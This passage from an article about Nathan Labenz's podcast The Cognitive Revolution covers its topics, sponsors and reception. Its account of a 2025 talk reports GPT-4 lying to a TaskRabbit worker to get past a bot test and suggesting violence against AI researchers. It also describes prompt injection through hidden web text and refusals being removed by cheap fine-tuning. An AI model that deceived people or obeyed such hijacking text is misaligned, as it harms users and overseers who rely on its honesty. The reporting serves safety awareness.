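| Safety and policy | 3 | 7.1 | 22% |
| Science | 2 | 6.6 | 21% |
| Mixed (AI:AM) | 3 | 6.5 | 20% |

Two of these episodes could be classified differently. Kyle Corbitt's episode on customising AI models is technical enough to count as science, and Cameron Berg's on AI consciousness discusses the welfare of Anthropic's models, which some people would count as safety. If both were moved, episodes on products and business would still outnumber those on safety by six to four.

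The safety conversations averaged 2 hours 22 minutes, compared with 1 hour 41 minutes for those on products and business. Much of the difference comes from one cross-post, a three-hour interview with Ajeya Cotra from the 80,000 Hours podcast about a possible period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The other two safety episodes averaged just under two hours.

Fifteen episodes are a small sample, and the mix of episodes changes. Of the eight October 2025 episodes in The Cognitive Revolution's *Archive*, only two were plainly about a company's products. Two others were about using AI for scientific discovery, and one was with the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

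Labenz and Narayanan also mix the subjects within an episode. Their June 2026 highlights, *AI:AM #4*, began with whether AI models have experiences, then moved to "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of society bit by bit as AI takes over more roles. The engineering and business advice came last, according to The Cognitive Revolution's description, so listeners who wanted only that had to hear the other topics first or skip ahead. The format was much the same on 26 November, when interviews with Nick Allardice, Tom Davidson and Mackenzie Arnold covered AI control, superintelligence and market pressures, according to Pod Engine.

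### What Labenz argues

Labenz says his show approaches AI "from the perspective of AI engineers". He said this in the show's episode *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*, while introducing his own appearance on Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's podcast about AI safety and philosophy. He founded Waymark and invests in AI start-ups, so he also has a financial interest in the industry.

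He stated his position most famously in two interviews with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. The first, in December 2023, covered his testing of GPT-4 and the turmoil over OpenAI's leadership. The second, in January 2024, covered the rift between people worried about AI safety and accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and with few restrictions.

Labenz told Wiblin that he welcomes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, which have one purpose and so aren't going to take over the world or surprise their makers by starting to do science. He called a system that can do science and pursue any long-range goal "a whole different kind of animal". He said he tries to be an example of someone who champions the first kind of technology while worrying about the second.

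This leaves room for accelerationists and safety researchers to agree about a lot of technology. It helps less with general systems that are already useful. By February 2025, Labenz was telling an audience he was excited about AI that designs treatments for viruses, which is close to the science he had worried about a year earlier. The two positions are compatible if his concern is whether people can control such systems, but then the distinction between narrow and general systems settles much less than it first seems to.

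His spring 2026 appearance on *The Intelligence Horizon* gives some idea of how he answers pessimists. The Cognitive Revolution subtitled the episode "Nathan finds Hope Amidst Chaos", and about ten minutes of it are on "defense in depth". In AI safety, this usually means combining several imperfect safeguards so that one failure doesn't lead to disaster.

### A safety talk for technology managers

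The clearest case of Labenz taking safety research to an industry audience is an online talk he gave in February 2025. The host was Gene Kim, co-author of *The Phoenix Project*, a novel popular with software managers. Kim had heard two episodes in which Labenz interviewed Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. He asked Labenz to present findings on deception, scheming and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

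Labenz (2025) began *Research Revealing Deception And Scheming In LLMs* by provisionally defining intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals in ways that people don't fully understand. His example was reading handwritten digits, which people do easily even though they can't write down the rules they use. When he asked Claude to write such rules as ordinary code, the program got 14% of the digits right, compared with about 10% for guessing. The best rule-based method he could find got about 80%, while trained AI models get 99.7%.

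The rest of his argument depends on that definition. Because nobody writes the rules, an AI system can find solutions that people have missed, but it can also behave in ways its makers didn't plan and can't easily rule out.

He spent most of the first 13 minutes on the benefits. He cited a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which Waymo's self-driving cars caused 80 to 90% less property damage and injury than human drivers. He also described a team of AI agents that designed about 90 small antibody-like molecules against the Covid virus, two of which worked against both new variants and the original in laboratory tests. He also mentioned that Google DeepMind had said its planning software could double a container shipper's profitability, but he asked how much wealth and power that would concentrate in big technology companies.

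Labenz then gave examples of GPT-4 behaving badly. Before its release, GPT-4 hired a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked if it was a robot. In his own testing of an early version, Labenz played a person growing more and more frightened of AI. The model suggested that this person might target AI researchers or executives for assassination or kidnapping.

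Other examples were closer to his listeners' jobs. Hidden text on a web page can hijack an AI system that reads it. A customer can talk a company's AI assistant into attacking the company's own software. A company can accidentally remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests by training it further on harmless examples, and in one experiment this cost less than a dollar.

Labenz told the audience that they needed to deploy AI responsibly, both for the world and for their own businesses. The business reason probably matters more to someone who has to approve a product launch. Kim made a similar point when he predicted that most companies' quality and security teams wouldn't have plans to test for these behaviours. A team can look for hijacking before a launch, but it is much harder to test whether a very capable system would stay under human control, and fixing hijacking doesn't solve that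 problem.

Labenz's October 2025 conversation with Torenberg on the podcast of a16z, an investment firm, is weaker evidence of safety arguments reaching industry. Labenz and Torenberg summarised it as a discussion of whether AI progress was slowing, the debate over GPT-5, the future of engineering work and a positive vision for AI. They didn't mention safety, and nothing in the summary suggests that Labenz used his access to the firm's audience mainly to talk about risk.

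### Recruiting from the audience

In six consecutive episodes from 3 to 19 December 2025, Labenz recruited for safety research by appealing to "AI builders" to consider the MATS fellowship. Torenberg and Labenz's notes describe the fellowship as a fully funded 12-week programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors.

The notices reached people who had chosen episodes on other subjects. They ran with interviews about a Polish language model, how a Chinese AI company releases models so quickly, and how much energy and water AI uses. MATS was also one of the sponsors of both parts of the year-end live show, so it probably paid for at least some of this promotion.

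The notices used a web address made for the show's listeners, so MATS could count how many people followed the link and perhaps how many applied. The notes include no figures. The 80,000 Hours advertisements of August 2024 also had their own address, but My Podcast Data doesn't show how many listeners took up the offer.

One listener did describe a career change, though it was towards building AI. In an August 2023 review, a web developer wrote that the podcast had been a guide and a "catalyst" for a new job as an AI engineer at a very large company. The reviewer had listened to every episode from the first and studied any concept that was unclear. This is a single account, but it fits the show's engineering approach to AI.

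### Who recommends it

Most of the prominent praise for The Cognitive Revolution is on the *Acclaim* page of its own website. The page reproduces social media posts, and the show had an incentive to choose flattering ones.

- Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later advised the White House, wrote in November 2024 that it was his most listened-to podcast of the year. He has also been a guest.
- swyx, the online name of Shawn Wang, co-hosts *Latent Space*. In October 2023 he praised an hour-long recap of recent papers on safety and on the inner workings of AI models, calling it "by far the best in this space".
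- Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired* who went on to found a drone company, named the show in January 2024 as one of three "gold standards", along with *Latent Space* and *No Priors*. He preferred hosts who were technical experts to journalists.
- Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic* and also a former *Wired* editor, praised one episode that he had heard on his commute. He liked that it got more interesting as it went along.

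Kim's praise comes from outside the site. He told his own audience that he had listened to nearly every episode, though he was introducing a speaker he had invited.

Only swyx and Kim singled out the safety material. Both work with software professionals, so their comments are the best evidence here that the material appeals to some of the people the show is made for. But swyx had appeared on the show eight days before his post, and podcast hosts often recommend each other.

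Some of the other posts come from people with a stake in the show or its guests. Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, strongly recommended an episode whose guests were from his team. Another post is by Andrew Lee, whose company, Tasklet, sponsors the show.

### Disagreement and complaints

Few people seem to have published detailed criticism of the show's framing. Several people who are more worried about AI than Labenz have instead made their case on his podcast feed.

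One is Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, a podcast about whether AI will cause human extinction. In 2025 he and Labenz recorded a crossover episode, which Labenz published as The Cognitive Revolution's *AI News Crossover*. They discussed Nvidia's share price and OpenAI's valuation, then spent most of the last 70 minutes on safety, including an Anthropic paper on the inner workings of AI models and the prospects for international cooperation. The episode was a conversation about the news and hardly a critique of the podcast.

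Other guests have disagreed that AI development can go on much as it is. In December 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 60 to 70%. The same month Labenz cross-posted a debate from Shapira's show about whether to ban developing superintelligence. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute defended a moratorium until there was broad scientific agreement and public support. Ball argued against it, stressing experimentation, competition and practical difficulties.

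In May 2026 Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, went further. He told Labenz that only an international agreement to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could prevent a loss of human control. His argument reached the same subscribers as the podcast's much narrower advice on testing a company's chatbot. It is unclear whether such episodes change anyone's mind, and Brooks suspected that many of Labenz's viewers were already convinced.

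Ordinary listeners have been blunter about the show itself. Chartable, a podcast analytics service, collected 22 Apple Podcasts reviews from February 2023 to November 2024, three of them critical. One reviewer complained about the sound quality. Another, in March 2023, liked the guests and questions but said the hosts sometimes talk as if they want to sound smart. None of the three reviewers objected to hype or advertising, although the German reviewer quoted on Rephonic complained about the number of sponsors.

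The third is the most direct attack on the show's framing. On 1 November 2024 a reviewer called NeoDadaist wrote that it was unethical to entertain "what a totalitarian leader would bring to AI", and that the show's narrow focus "normalizes what we should never tolerate". The reviewer probably meant Donald Trump, since the American presidential election was four days away, but didn't name him. The complaint applies to any specialist programme that judges politicians mainly on its own subject. Listeners who think AI is the most important issue in an election would see that focus as a reason to listen.

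### Sponsors and investors as subjects

Labenz often interviews people about companies with commercial ties to the show. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sponsored at least 12 of the 15 episodes from spring 2026, according to Torenberg and Labenz's notes. In one of those episodes, Berg discussed Anthropic's research on emotions in its models and its reports on Claude's welfare.

In another, Lee said it was difficult to compete with Anthropic while also buying from it. He pointed out that customers who subscribed to Claude directly got far more use for their money than companies like his, which build products on Anthropic's models. The show aired this complaint even though Anthropic was a sponsor. Lee's company also sponsored the show that spring, and this was his fourth appearance.

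In December 2025, eight months after a16z announced that it was buying Turpentine, Labenz interviewed Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill meant to reduce the risk of AI catastrophes. Torenberg and Labenz's notes list "why a16z-backed ads are targeting him" among the topics. A host trying to please the firm would probably have avoided that subject, though one interview can't show how he treats a16z in general.

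Advertising was harder to distinguish from programming in an episode from late November 2025. Labenz published an instalment of *Agents of Scale*, a podcast made by the software company Zapier, in which Zapier's chief executive interviewed the head of a company that sells AI sales staff. The episode notes included Zapier's promotional copy, and within a week *Agents of Scale* was among the show's sponsors. It is unclear from the notes whether Zapier paid for the episode.
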